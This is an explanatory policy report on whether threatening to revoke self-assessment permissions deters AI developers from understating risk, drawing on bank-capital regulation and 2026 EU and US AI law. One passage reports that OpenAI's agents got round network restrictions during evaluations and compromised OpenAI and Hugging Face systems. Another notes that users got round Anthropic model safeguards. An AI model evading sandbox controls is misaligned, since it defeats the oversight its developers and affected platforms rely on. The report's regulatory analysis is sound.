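# Whether the threat of revocation deters AI developers from understating risk

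## How a revocable permission to assess one's own risk works

A self-assessment permission is a regulator's agreement to rely on a firm's own assessment of its risks when setting the firm's obligations or judging whether it has met them. The regulator can revoke all or part of the permission, after which the firm must follow rules or assessments it does not control. Banking has used this arrangement the longest. Since the late 1990s, large banks have used their own statistical models, with their supervisors' approval, to calculate how much of their shareholders' money they must keep against losses, and supervisors can withdraw that approval. Developers of advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also do much of the testing of their own models. A government that relies on those tests faces the same problem as bank supervisors, because a firm gains when its risks look small. The threat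 of revocation is meant to deter the firm from understating them.

### Why a regulator relies on the firm

The usual justification for letting a firm assess its own risk is that it knows more than the regulator. Weber (2010), in *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy*, traces how this argument won in banking. Weber describes a capital requirement, the minimum of shareholders' funds that a bank must have to absorb losses, as both a buffer and a tax on riskier business. Both functions depend on measuring risk tolerably well. The first international accord on bank capital, in 1988, measured it crudely. A loan to a solid multinational required the same capital as a loan to a struggling start-up, so a bank that wanted more return for the same capital had a reason to prefer the start-up. Banks then grew more complex through the 1990s, and Weber argues that supervisors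 adopted the banks' own models because they could no longer follow the banks' real risks from outside.

An AI developer similarly knows more about its model than any outsider does. It has the model, the training records and the staff who ran the tests, and it may use the model for weeks before the public hears of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack capabilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

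A firm's superior knowledge also makes it easier for the firm to put risk lower than the evidence warrants, because a regulator who relies on the firm for want of that evidence is badly placed to notice. A lower figure frees capital for a bank, and it can let an AI developer release a model earlier or with fewer safeguards. The gap in knowledge can therefore also support the opposite conclusion. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes regulating AI models on the pattern of aircraft certification, counts developers' superior knowledge as a reason to make them demonstrate safety to a regulator before they may sell anything.

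### The bank procedure, step by step

The Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors from the major economies agree common standards, issued a market risk amendment in 1996 that let banks use internal models for the risk of losses on their trading positions. An internal model is a bank's own statistical model of its risks, which it uses with its supervisor's approval to set its capital requirement. Basel II, the accord of 2004, extended the use of internal models to losses from unpaid loans and from operational failures such as fraud. National authorities wrote these standards into their own rules, so the details vary, but the sequence is much the same everywhere.

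A bank applies for permission by showing the supervisor its model, the data behind it and the people who run it. The supervisor examines these before approving the model, often on conditions. Under the 1996 amendment, even an approved model had to produce a value-at-risk (VaR) figure, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. The amendment set that share at 1 in 100 and, for the capital calculation, required the measure to cover losses over ten trading days.

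The capital requirement then follows by arithmetic. In outline:

capital requirement = multiplier × average VaR over the last 60 trading days

The multiplier is at least 3. At that minimum, a bank whose model puts VaR at a steady €100 million must have €300 million of capital against its trading positions. If the bank adjusts the model to lower that figure to €80 million, the requirement drops to €240 million, freeing €60 million of shareholders' money for other uses even though the portfolio is just as risky. The rules described next exist because of this incentive.

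Once the model is in use, the supervisor compares each day's trading result with the one-day VaR that the bank reported. A day when the loss exceeds the reported VaR is called an exception. A sound model should produce two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. If the count is well above that, the supervisor raises the multiplier, to a maximum of 4, and asks what is wrong. The detection lag is the time between an optimistic assessment and the regulator learning that it was wrong. It can be fairly short for trading positions, because every trading day tests the model. It is much longer for loans, because a model that underestimates the chance of default can look right for years, until a recession arrives.

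As a last step, the supervisor can withdraw approval if it finds serious faults in a bank's model. The bank must then calculate its capital requirement using the standardised approach, the regulator's own formula, which banks without an approved model already use. The formula often sets a higher requirement than the model did, so a bank that loses approval may have to hold more capital. Avoiding that extra capital is a large part of why banks want their own models.

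The threat to withdraw a bank's permission is credible only if the bank expects the regulator to carry it out, and the Basel Committee itself later admitted that withdrawal had not been a credible option. Economists call this a commitment problem, or time inconsistency, because a threat to punish is hard to carry out once punishing would also hurt whoever made the threat. The result is often forbearance, in which a regulator chooses not to use a power even though the conditions for using it are met. Weber, writing after the 2008 financial crisis, concluded that adopting internal models had created more problems than it solved, partly because it exposed supervisors to capture by the firms whose models they were supposed to judge.

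### Deliberate, negligent and sincere optimism

A low figure on a form can come about in three ways, and a threat of revocation does not bear on them equally.

A firm may knowingly report a lower risk than its staff's evidence suggests because it gains from doing so. The threat of revocation seems designed for this case. The firm has compared what it gains with what it might lose, and a regulator can change that comparison by making the loss larger or more likely.

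A firm may understate a risk because it failed to look for it. *Certified Safe* recounts an American example from 1937, when drug makers could clear their own products for sale. The S.E. Massengill company's laboratory checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity. The company shipped 633 crates of it. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The threat of losing a permission can deter this sort of negligence, because testing costs money and the threat gives the firm a reason to spend it. But it works only if the firm expects somebody to ask what it tested. The threat can even discourage testing. If a regulator punishes firms for hiding bad results and goes easy on firms that have none, the safest course for a cynical manager is to order fewer tests.

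A firm may also understate risk because it did the work and sincerely believed an answer that was wrong. Such a firm thinks the chance of anyone proving it wrong is close to zero, so even a very large penalty does little to deter it. If the regulator announced that it would revoke permission for any serious error, whatever the cause, a firm might add a margin of safety, but only if it already doubted its own methods.

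The threat of revocation does less to prevent understated risk when sincere error is common, and there is reason to think it is common in AI. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that dangerous capabilities can arise in a model unpredictably and go undetected, even by the company that trained it. If they are right, a good share of the assessments that understate risk will come from honest people with inadequate tests. A bigger penalty would do little to correct these assessments, though better tests and outside scrutiny would help.

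A regulator also cannot easily tell afterwards whether a firm made a sincere mistake or was at fault. Between May and July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models got round network restrictions during the company's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. That could have been a sincere misreading of an ambiguous signal or a failure to follow up a clear one. A regulator that wants to revoke permission only for fault has to decide which it was, when the firm holds most of the records and has a strong incentive to say the mistake was sincere.

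### What exists for AI in late 2026

No government appears to have given an AI developer the kind of revocable permission to assess its own risk that regulators give banks. The European Union's AI Act, the Californian and New York statutes, and the federal arrangements in the United States include no step at which an authority approves a developer's method of assessing risk, so there is no approval to withdraw. Developers assess their own models because a law requires it or because they have promised to, and an authority can punish a developer that neglects its legal duty.

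AI regulation also lacks a standard fallback. A bank that loses permission to use its own risk model must use the standardised approach, but nobody has written a formula that turns the features of an AI model into an agreed measure of danger. A regulator who stopped trusting a developer's assessment would therefore have to obtain another one or act against the model itself.

The European Union comes closest to this arrangement. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can serve many different purposes, must document them, and providers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce it. A code of practice, which providers may choose to sign, spells out how. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a provider may instead comply with the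 code's three chapters in some other way. Either way, the developer assesses the risk, and the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, checks the assessment.

Providers' duties under the EU AI Act began in 2025, but the Commission could investigate and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release.

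The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out what the Commission may ask of a provider. It may ask the provider to bring itself into compliance, to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk across the Union, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The power to demand risk reduction is the closest thing in AI law to revocation, because it puts the Commission's evaluation in place of the developer's. A recall is far more drastic than anything in the bank procedure, because a bank that loses its model goes on trading under a different formula, while a developer whose model is recalled has only an older model to sell in its place. A recall would be even more drastic for a dominant developer, an AI company whose models, staff or services a government or an economy could not quickly replace.

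So far the Commission has sent formal requests for information, the first in late August 2026 (Mätzler gives the date as the 24th, Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* as the 29th). One set concerned safety, security and independent evaluation of models. Each request must include a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman reminded reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with actual incidents. The AI Office has modest resources for enforcement. A study by the think tank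 Pour Demain, discussed in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to plan for the risks of using them inside the company, carry out the plan, and report on their safeguards and the remaining risk. Maheshwari and colleagues found these duties close enough to those in the European code that one standard report could satisfy all three. The developer writes that report, and the state's attorney general can sue over violations, in California for up to $1 million each. A developer that violates these laws risks a financial penalty that is small for a company of its size, but doesn't lose permission to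 assess its own risk.

The federal government has relied on promises. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Yet it also reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic that month that it would need export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found that users could get round the models' safeguards. If the account is accurate (it comes from a minor news site), the government took away a developer's freedom to export its models without a licence because their safeguards had proved weaker than supposed. The effect resembles revocation, but the decision had no basis in any prior agreement about how Anthropic should assess risk, so no developer could have known beforehand what would trigger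 it.

President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. The company runs technical controls on its models, an internal team checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the faults. The government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no test method, and a company loses no legal permission if its assessments prove to have understated risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who examined the industry's arrangements in October 2026, wrote that at most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

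### Proposals for licensing and approval

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues set out two main ways to enforce safety standards for frontier AI. Governments could give a supervisory authority the power to identify and punish violations, or they could require companies to hold a licence before releasing, or perhaps even developing, a frontier model. In both versions, the developer would still assess its own model's risks, and outside experts would scrutinise the work.

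*Certified Safe* proposes a more detailed scheme, in which a company would need authorisation before training any model above a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator would list requirements for the model, and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. The company could deploy the model, on stated conditions, only after it had run the experiments and the regulator had verified the results. The company would still assess its own risk, since it would design and run the tests, but the model would stay off the market unless the regulator approved it. A bank supervisor, by contrast, has to act to withdraw a model. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or build reliable experiments for them, and that a company might use an unapproved model internally.

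Congress had several narrower drafts before it by the end of 2026. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The Hugging Face breach, disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

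Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Developers would test their models and publish the results. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them regularly and report any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill within 72 hours. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Year after year of optimistic assessments would not be grounds for stopping a company's model unless it also posed such a risk. A firm drafting a bill that would regulate it can be expected to set a high bar, although a high bar also protects developers from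 arbitrary orders.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act, released on 1 October 2026 and not yet introduced as a bill, is the proposal that borrows most openly from banking. Under the terms described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would come up for reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government testing facilities, so the developer would not control that assessment. Executives would also sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so the penalty would discourage executives from deliberately understating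 risk but would not apply to honest mistakes.

None of this was law at the start of December 2026. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, one of the main bipartisan bills on frontier AI, was already being rewritten, possibly without its Republican co-author. Republicans still held the White House, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) treats both the scope and the timing of any new law as uncertain.

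## The conditions under which a threat of revocation deters

Revocation is a punishment, and economists have thought about punishment in much the same way since Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) applied the ordinary theory of choice to breaking the law. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. For somebody who cares only about the average outcome, an offence that brings in Y and carries a punishment f with probability p is worth Y − pf, so it is no longer worthwhile once pf exceeds Y. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as burglary. It probably fits a regulated firm better than it fits most burglars, because the firm employs people to calculate expected gains and losses.

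Revocation calls for two changes to the formula. Becker's p is the share of offences that end in a conviction, which runs together catching offenders and punishing them. A regulator can learn that a firm understated a risk and still leave its permission alone, so the two chances need separate symbols. The regulator may also take years to learn of it, and a distant loss weighs less with a firm than the same loss tomorrow. With those changes, an optimistic assessment does not pay if

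G < p × q × L × d

G is the firm's gain from the optimistic assessment, p the chance that the regulator discovers it, q the chance that the regulator then revokes the permission, and L the firm's loss from revocation. The discount for delay, d, equals 1 if revocation would be immediate and falls towards 0 as the delay grows. Deterrence depends on the firm's own estimate of each term.

### What the terms mean for an AI developer

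G is how much more the developer gains from an optimistic assessment than from an accurate one, which is usually much less than the value of the model. A developer that finds no dangerous capability in a model can release it sooner, leave out a filter that would annoy legitimate customers, and spend less on security and testing. If an accurate assessment would have delayed the release by two months, G includes two months' profit and whatever the developer would have lost to a rival during the delay.

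The chance of discovery, p, depends on who else can examine the model and on whether the risk ever becomes visible. The regulator may never learn of a dangerous capability that no user draws out. The chance of revocation, q, depends on the regulator's willingness to act on what it knows. Judging by the history of bank supervision, q may be low.

L is the difference between the developer's profits with the permission and its profits without it. A bank that lost its permission would have to find more capital, while a developer might have to wait for somebody else's tests before each release or adopt safeguards that it would not have chosen. L is smaller if the developer can win the permission back within a year. L excludes losses that follow from the discovery itself, such as customers leaving or victims suing, because they would occur whether or not the regulator revoked the permission. These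 losses can still deter, because a developer that fears them has less to gain from understating risk, so a weaker threat of revocation is enough to deter it.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose an optimistic assessment would gain a developer $2 billion, the regulator has an even chance of discovering it (p = 0.5), and revocation would cost the developer $20 billion. With no delay, the threat deters if 2 < 0.5 × q × 20, so q must exceed 0.20. If the loss would come after five years and the developer discounts the future at 15 percent a year, then d = 1/1.15⁵, or about 0.50. The loss then counts for about half as much, so q must exceed about 0.40.

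| Loss from revocation | q needed if revocation is immediate | q needed if it comes after five years |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| $5 billion | 0.80 | 1.61 |

With a $5 billion loss and a five-year delay, deterrence would require a probability of revocation above 1, so even a regulator who always revoked would fail to deter developers. To deter them, the regulator would have to raise the chance of discovery above 0.80 and revoke every time, or discover the understated risk sooner.

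A company racing for customers, or one that must soon raise money, may discount the future at 30 percent rather than 15. The $20 billion threat with a five-year delay then deters only if q is at least 0.74. If understating risk saves the developer money every year until somebody notices, a longer detection lag also increases G, in addition to postponing the punishment.

A fine adds to the expected loss, though perhaps not much. The European Union's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. Even if it were certain and immediate, that fine would offset less than a third of the $2 billion gain.

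For a firm that cares only about averages, a decrease in one term on the right-hand side can be offset by an increase in another. Since detection costs money, a regulator could therefore save money by catching very few firms and punishing them severely. Becker saw that his analysis pointed this way for such offenders, but also that juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is very harsh. A regulator might likewise be reluctant to impose a very harsh penalty. Suppose it doubles L from $20 billion to $40 billion by threatening a complete recall instead of a narrower restriction, and firms, doubting that it would follow through, lower their estimate of q from 0.3 to 0.1. If p stays at 0.5, the expected loss before any discount falls from $3 billion to $2 billion, so the harsher threat deters less.

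### How far a firm shades its figures

The inequality treats optimism as a yes-or-no choice, whereas a firm also chooses how far to shade its assessment. Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, works out what honest reporting then requires. In her model, a bank makes an investment that fails with probability ω, which only the bank knows. It reports a probability ω′, which may be lower. The regulator sets a capital requirement K(ω′) on the strength of the report and charges a penalty T(ω′) if the investment fails. A bank that is neutral towards risk then receives

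1 − K(ω′) − ωT(ω′)

The bank will report the true figure only if it could not do better by moving slightly away from it, which means that at the true risk

K′(ω) = −ωT′(ω)

The extra penalty for slightly understating risk, multiplied by the chance that the bank has to pay it, must equal the capital the bank saves. So the penalty after a failure has to be heavier for a bank that reported less risk. Each €1 of capital saved must add €10 to the penalty if the true chance of failure is 1 in 10, and €1,000 if it is 1 in 1,000. Sizova found that the penalties banks actually faced were too weak to deter misreporting.

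Revoking a whole permission is a fixed penalty that doesn't grow with the size of the understatement. A firm that has already understated its risk by enough to lose its permission loses nothing more by understating it further, unless a larger understatement is easier to discover or harder for the regulator to overlook. A regulator can make the penalty grow with the understatement by revoking part of a permission, or by raising a requirement in steps as bank supervisors do with the multiplier.

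### Blum's case for a requirement that ignores reported risk

If p and q are low and hard to raise, a regulator can try to change G and L instead. *Why 'Basel II' May Need a Leverage Ratio Restriction* (Blum, 2007) shows how this might work for banks.

Blum's model has a safer and a riskier type of bank, and only the bank knows which type it is. The regulator requires more capital from a bank that reports high risk, so the riskier bank can hold less capital by claiming to be safe. Because supervisors have limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks, the riskier bank may not report its risk truthfully. Blum's remedy is a leverage ratio, which sets a minimum ratio of capital to assets regardless of the risk a bank reports.

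The remedy depends on limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they have put into a company. If a bank's losses exceed its capital, depositors or the fund that insures them must bear the rest. Shareholders therefore have something like a put option, the right to sell an asset at a fixed price even after its value has fallen. That option is worth more to them when the bank has less capital.

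In a hypothetical example, a risky bank has assets of €100 million and a 1 in 10 chance of losing €12 million. It must have €10 million of capital if it reports honestly, but only €4 million if it claims to be safe.

- An honest bank leaves €2 million of the loss to the insurance fund, which is worth €0.2 million on average to its shareholders. A dishonest bank leaves €8 million, worth €0.8 million. Lying therefore gains €0.6 million.
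- The supervisor can take at most the €4 million of capital that the dishonest bank has. If the chance of its catching the bank and doing so is 1 in 10, the expected punishment is €0.4 million, and the lie pays.
- Now the regulator requires at least €6 million from every bank. A dishonest bank leaves only €6 million of the loss to others, so lying gains €0.4 million. The supervisor can now take €6 million, so the expected punishment is €0.6 million, and the lie no longer pays.

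The minimum reduces what the bank gains from limited liability and increases what it has to lose, the two effects that Blum identifies, without making the supervisor any better at catching or punishing anyone. But safer banks in the example must find €2 million that their own risk does not require.

Other economists doubt that a leverage ratio is the right remedy. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, argues that Blum's result depends on having only two types of bank. With more types, a regulator who cannot use penalties should make the capital requirement less sensitive to reported risk in general, rather than set a floor under it. In Colliard's model, a floor can even make reporting worse. It restricts lending by the safer banks, which raises interest rates and gives the riskier banks, which the floor does not bind, more reason to report low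 risk so they can lend more. Kiema and Jokivuolle (2011), in *Leverage ratio requirement, credit allocation and bank stability*, find that banks specialising in low-risk loans can respond to a leverage ratio by making high-risk loans too. If every bank's models have badly misjudged the supposedly low-risk loans, a 3 percent ratio might make banks less stable.

Blum's diagnosis survives these objections. Where punishment is weak, a regulator has to reduce the reward for reporting low risk, and Colliard's remedy also does this. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be safeguards that every developer of a sufficiently powerful model must adopt, whatever its assessment concludes. A developer that must protect its model against theft in any case saves less by finding the model harmless. But safeguards would mostly lower G, whereas bank capital also gives the supervisor something to take. To get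 the same effect, an AI regulator would need a further measure, perhaps a bond that the developer forfeits on revocation.

### Firms with little left to lose

Limited liability also caps L. A developer that will run out of money unless it releases a model this year places little value on having permission next year, so the threat of revocation may not change its behavior, however high p and q are.

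Becker showed that raising the chance of punishment deters an offender who likes risk more than an equal percentage rise in its severity does, and deters an offender who dislikes risk less. A company that keeps its gains and can leave its worst losses to others will behave much like an offender who likes risk. Better detection will therefore probably deter such a company more than a heavier penalty.

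The threat of revocation is weakest when developers understate the risk of rare disasters. Colliard considers bank risk models that agree about ordinary losses and differ only about extreme ones, so the regulator cannot learn that a bank's model was too optimistic until an extreme loss occurs. Because the bank reported low risk, it was allowed to borrow heavily, and the loss bankrupts it, leaving the regulator nothing to take away. Colliard finds that the regulator could still obtain honest reports by promising to rescue troubled banks that had reported high risk while letting the others fail. Without rescues, it could set capital requirements high enough for even an optimistic bank to survive and face punishment, or let banks that report high risk keep more profit. Each of these options either uses public money or prevents some worthwhile lending.

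An AI developer whose model had contributed to a catastrophe might be in the position of the failed bank. Under Sizova's condition, a regulator would have to threaten a penalty of $100 billion, imposed after the event, to deter a developer from saving $100 million by understating a 1 in 1,000 risk. It would then have to collect that penalty from a company that might already have failed. A threat of revocation can deter more effectively if the regulator can act on earlier evidence, such as a near miss or a failed independent test, while the company still has a business to protect.

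### Whether the threat makes firms look less hard for bad news

A firm can lower the chance of discovery by hiding what it knows or by choosing not to find out. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) describes how closer monitoring can lead a bank to produce less information. In the paper's example, a bank that owes $1 can invest $1 in a project that returns $2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The value of the bank's other assets depends on which of four equally likely states the world is in. If the project fails and those assets do not cover the debt, creditors bear part of the loss.

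| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project succeeds | 10% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Gain to creditors and shareholders together ($) | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Gain to shareholders alone ($) | −0.17 | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.60 |

The regulator wants the bank to invest only if the state is 4. The shareholders also want to invest if it is 2, when creditors would bear much of the loss. The bank can run a detailed test that identifies the state, or a crude one that reveals only whether it is state 1. If the bank runs no test, the regulator forbids the project because it loses money on average.

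Suppose the regulator sees everything the bank finds out. If the bank runs the detailed test, the regulator allows investment only in state 4, and the shareholders expect 0.25 × 0.60, or $0.15. If the bank runs the crude test and rules out state 1, the regulator allows the investment because the remaining states are profitable on average. The shareholders then expect 0.25 × (0.22 − 0.08 + 0.60), or $0.185. So the bank runs the crude test and invests in state 3, where even its own shareholders lose money.

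If the regulator does not monitor, the bank runs both tests, shows the regulator only the crude result, and privately uses the detailed one to stay out of state 3. The regulator does better by not monitoring, because the expected gain to creditors and shareholders together is then $0.10, compared with $0.05 under monitoring.

The result depends on how much the bank wants the information for itself. When Leitner and Yilmaz reduce the bank's debt to $0.80, its shareholders gain less at the creditors' expense, and the bank runs the detailed test even though the regulator will see the result. In the general version of the model, full monitoring is best when the bank's private gain from information is high, because the bank will produce the information anyway. Full monitoring is also best when that gain is very low, because the bank would produce information only if the regulator hardly ever monitored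 it. When the gain is between these levels, the regulator does better by committing to monitor less often.

An AI developer has good commercial reasons to learn whether its model gives customers wrong answers. It has weaker commercial reasons to learn whether the model would help a stranger build a weapon, since most of the harm would fall on other people. Developers are therefore most likely to neglect tests for that kind of danger. The regulator in Leitner and Yilmaz's model only forbids investments and punishes nobody. Revocation is a punishment, so threatening it could make a firm even more reluctant to test, especially if a bad result in its files would later count as proof of fault.

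The objection is serious, but it depends on the regulator being unable to tell the developer which tests to run. A regulator can require certain tests as a condition of the permission and treat a missing one as a ground for revocation, so that a developer can no longer protect its permission by not testing. It can also be lenient with a developer that promptly reports a bad result, and reserve revocation for bad results that come to light some other way. Required tests, however, will cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

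Public knowledge helps too. Leitner and Yilmaz find that a bank produces more information when public models are more precise, because the regulator already knows something and the bank gains less by staying ignorant. By the same reasoning, AI developers might test their models more if a government institute also tested them, even if the institute's tests were cruder.

### Whether the threat can do anything about sincere error

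The threat cannot move a developer that is certain of a wrong answer, but few developers can be so certain, and one that knows it might be wrong has a reason to check. Suppose that further testing costs C and would lower the chance of a serious error from e₀ to e₁. The testing is worth its cost if

C < (e₀ − e₁) × p × q × L × d

With the invented values of $20 billion for L, 0.5 for p, 0.3 for q and 0.5 for d, a serious error carries an expected loss of $1.5 billion. Testing that cuts the chance of such an error from 20 percent to 10 percent is then worth up to $150 million to the developer, so the threat gives even a developer with no intent to deceive a financial reason to test more.

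This reply fails if the regulator excuses every honest mistake, because q is then zero for an honest developer and extra testing brings it no benefit. A regulator that excuses no mistakes will sometimes punish a careful developer for bad luck, and may be reluctant to do so. It could instead judge whether the developer did the work that a competent one would have done, which it can check from the records before anything has gone wrong. If no known test would reveal the danger, e₀ and e₁ are equal and no threat, however large, will produce a better assessment.

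Payments can reward accuracy more directly. In a simple version of Colliard's scheme, a bank that reports low risk might receive 105 from the regulator if losses stay low and nothing if they do not, while a bank that reports high risk receives 95 either way. Suppose losses stay low 95 percent of the time for a safe bank and 80 percent of the time for a risky one (all these figures are invented too). A safe bank expects about 100 from reporting low risk, so it does. A risky bank would expect only 84 from the same report, so it reports high risk and takes the 95. A bank that does not know its type gains by finding out. The scheme works only if outcomes occur often enough to tell good forecasts from bad ones. AI catastrophes are too rare for that, but a regulator could reward a developer for correctly predicting how its model will do in an independent test.

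How much a threat of revocation can deter depends on how much of the understatement is deliberate. Colliard proposes a test for banks. A rise in the demand for loans or a tighter capital rule should push more banks towards optimistic risk models if they understate risk to gain an advantage, but should not affect their choice of model if they understate it by honest mistake. For AI developers, the comparable sign of deliberate understatement would be lower risk estimates when a rival was about to release a model.

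## How banks reported risk when under-reporting was penalised

Economists have applied versions of Colliard's test for deliberate understatement to banks, mostly by comparing banks short of capital with those that had plenty. A bank short of capital gains more from reporting low risk, because it might otherwise have to sell new shares at a poor price or cut its dividend. If the threat of penalties outweighed that gain for every bank, the banks short of capital would report as accurately as the rest.

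### Trading losses after a fall in equity

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, took VaR figures and exceptions from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Their data contain 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013. They counted exceptions because an accurate model produces about 0.63 a quarter however risky the portfolio is, whereas the level of VaR should rise with the risk a bank takes.

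Begley and colleagues then found that a fall of one standard deviation (a measure of how far a figure typically strays from its average) in a bank's equity, the shareholders' money in the bank, as a share of its assets led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. The sample average was 0.54. Their analysis allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as skill at modelling, and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. On some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that a bank with equity one standard deviation below that of a truthful bank understated its VaR by about 20 percent, which reduced the capital it had to hold against trading risk by a fifth. In 2008 that requirement averaged about $1.67 billion for the banks in the sample, so a fifth of it would be roughly $330 million.

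The effect was greater for banks with large trading businesses and for banks whose share price had recently dropped. It was greatest in the last quarter of 2008, just after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, when the same fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. These results are consistent with banks understating risk when capital is hard to raise.

It also fits a more innocent explanation. A bank that was badly prepared for the crisis would have lost equity and had a model that kept failing, even if nobody was deliberately understating risk. Begley and colleagues think this unlikely because banks update their models often. But updates have a limited effect if the model relies on old data. Bank of America's annual report for 2008 described a VaR model based on three years of past prices, and such a model would be slow to reflect a sudden rise in volatility.

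### The jump at the fifth exception

The Basel rules offer a way to separate bad models from bad incentives. A bank with up to four exceptions in the past year is in the green zone and faces no special scrutiny. A bank with five to nine is in the yellow zone, where its multiplier rises and it must prove that its model is sound. A bank with ten or more is in the red zone, where the multiplier reaches its maximum and the regulator can suspend the model.

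A bank that has had three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect one more in the coming quarter and still stay green, so it has a strong reason to be careful. A bank that has had four can expect to turn yellow whatever it does. Because it will face scrutiny anyway, it has less to lose by under-reporting its risk. The two banks' models should be of similar quality.

Begley and colleagues found that banks with three or fewer exceptions over three quarters averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, while banks with four to eight averaged 2.38. In a narrower comparison, banks with two or three past exceptions averaged 0.50 and banks with four to seven averaged 2.48. The link between low equity and later exceptions was also stronger among the banks heading for the yellow zone.

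Only 24 observations fall in that group, however, which is too few to settle the matter. Exceptions also tend to cluster, and a bank that has had six in nine months probably has a worse model, or is trading in worse markets, than a bank that has had two. Begley and colleagues still found the effect of equity in a separate check that allowed for past exceptions, which gives the finding some support.

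If the result is right, it is some good news for regulators, because banks that still had a clean record to protect behaved better than banks that had already lost theirs. The threat of scrutiny seems to deter a firm until the scrutiny begins, and the regulator then needs another threat.

### How little the multiplier punishes

A higher multiplier mostly corrects for an understated VaR and does little to punish it. Suppose that a bank reports only 75 percent of its true VaR and that its daily results follow a normal distribution. It will have about ten exceptions a year instead of two or three, enough to raise its multiplier from 3 to 4. Its capital requirement is then 4 × 0.75, or 3 times its true VaR, the same as an honest bank's. Until the multiplier rose, the requirement was only 2.25 times its true VaR, and the bank never has to make up the difference. A bank that understates its VaR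 by more than a quarter needs less capital than an honest one even at the highest multiplier. Any real punishment therefore has to come from the scrutiny or from the loss of the model.

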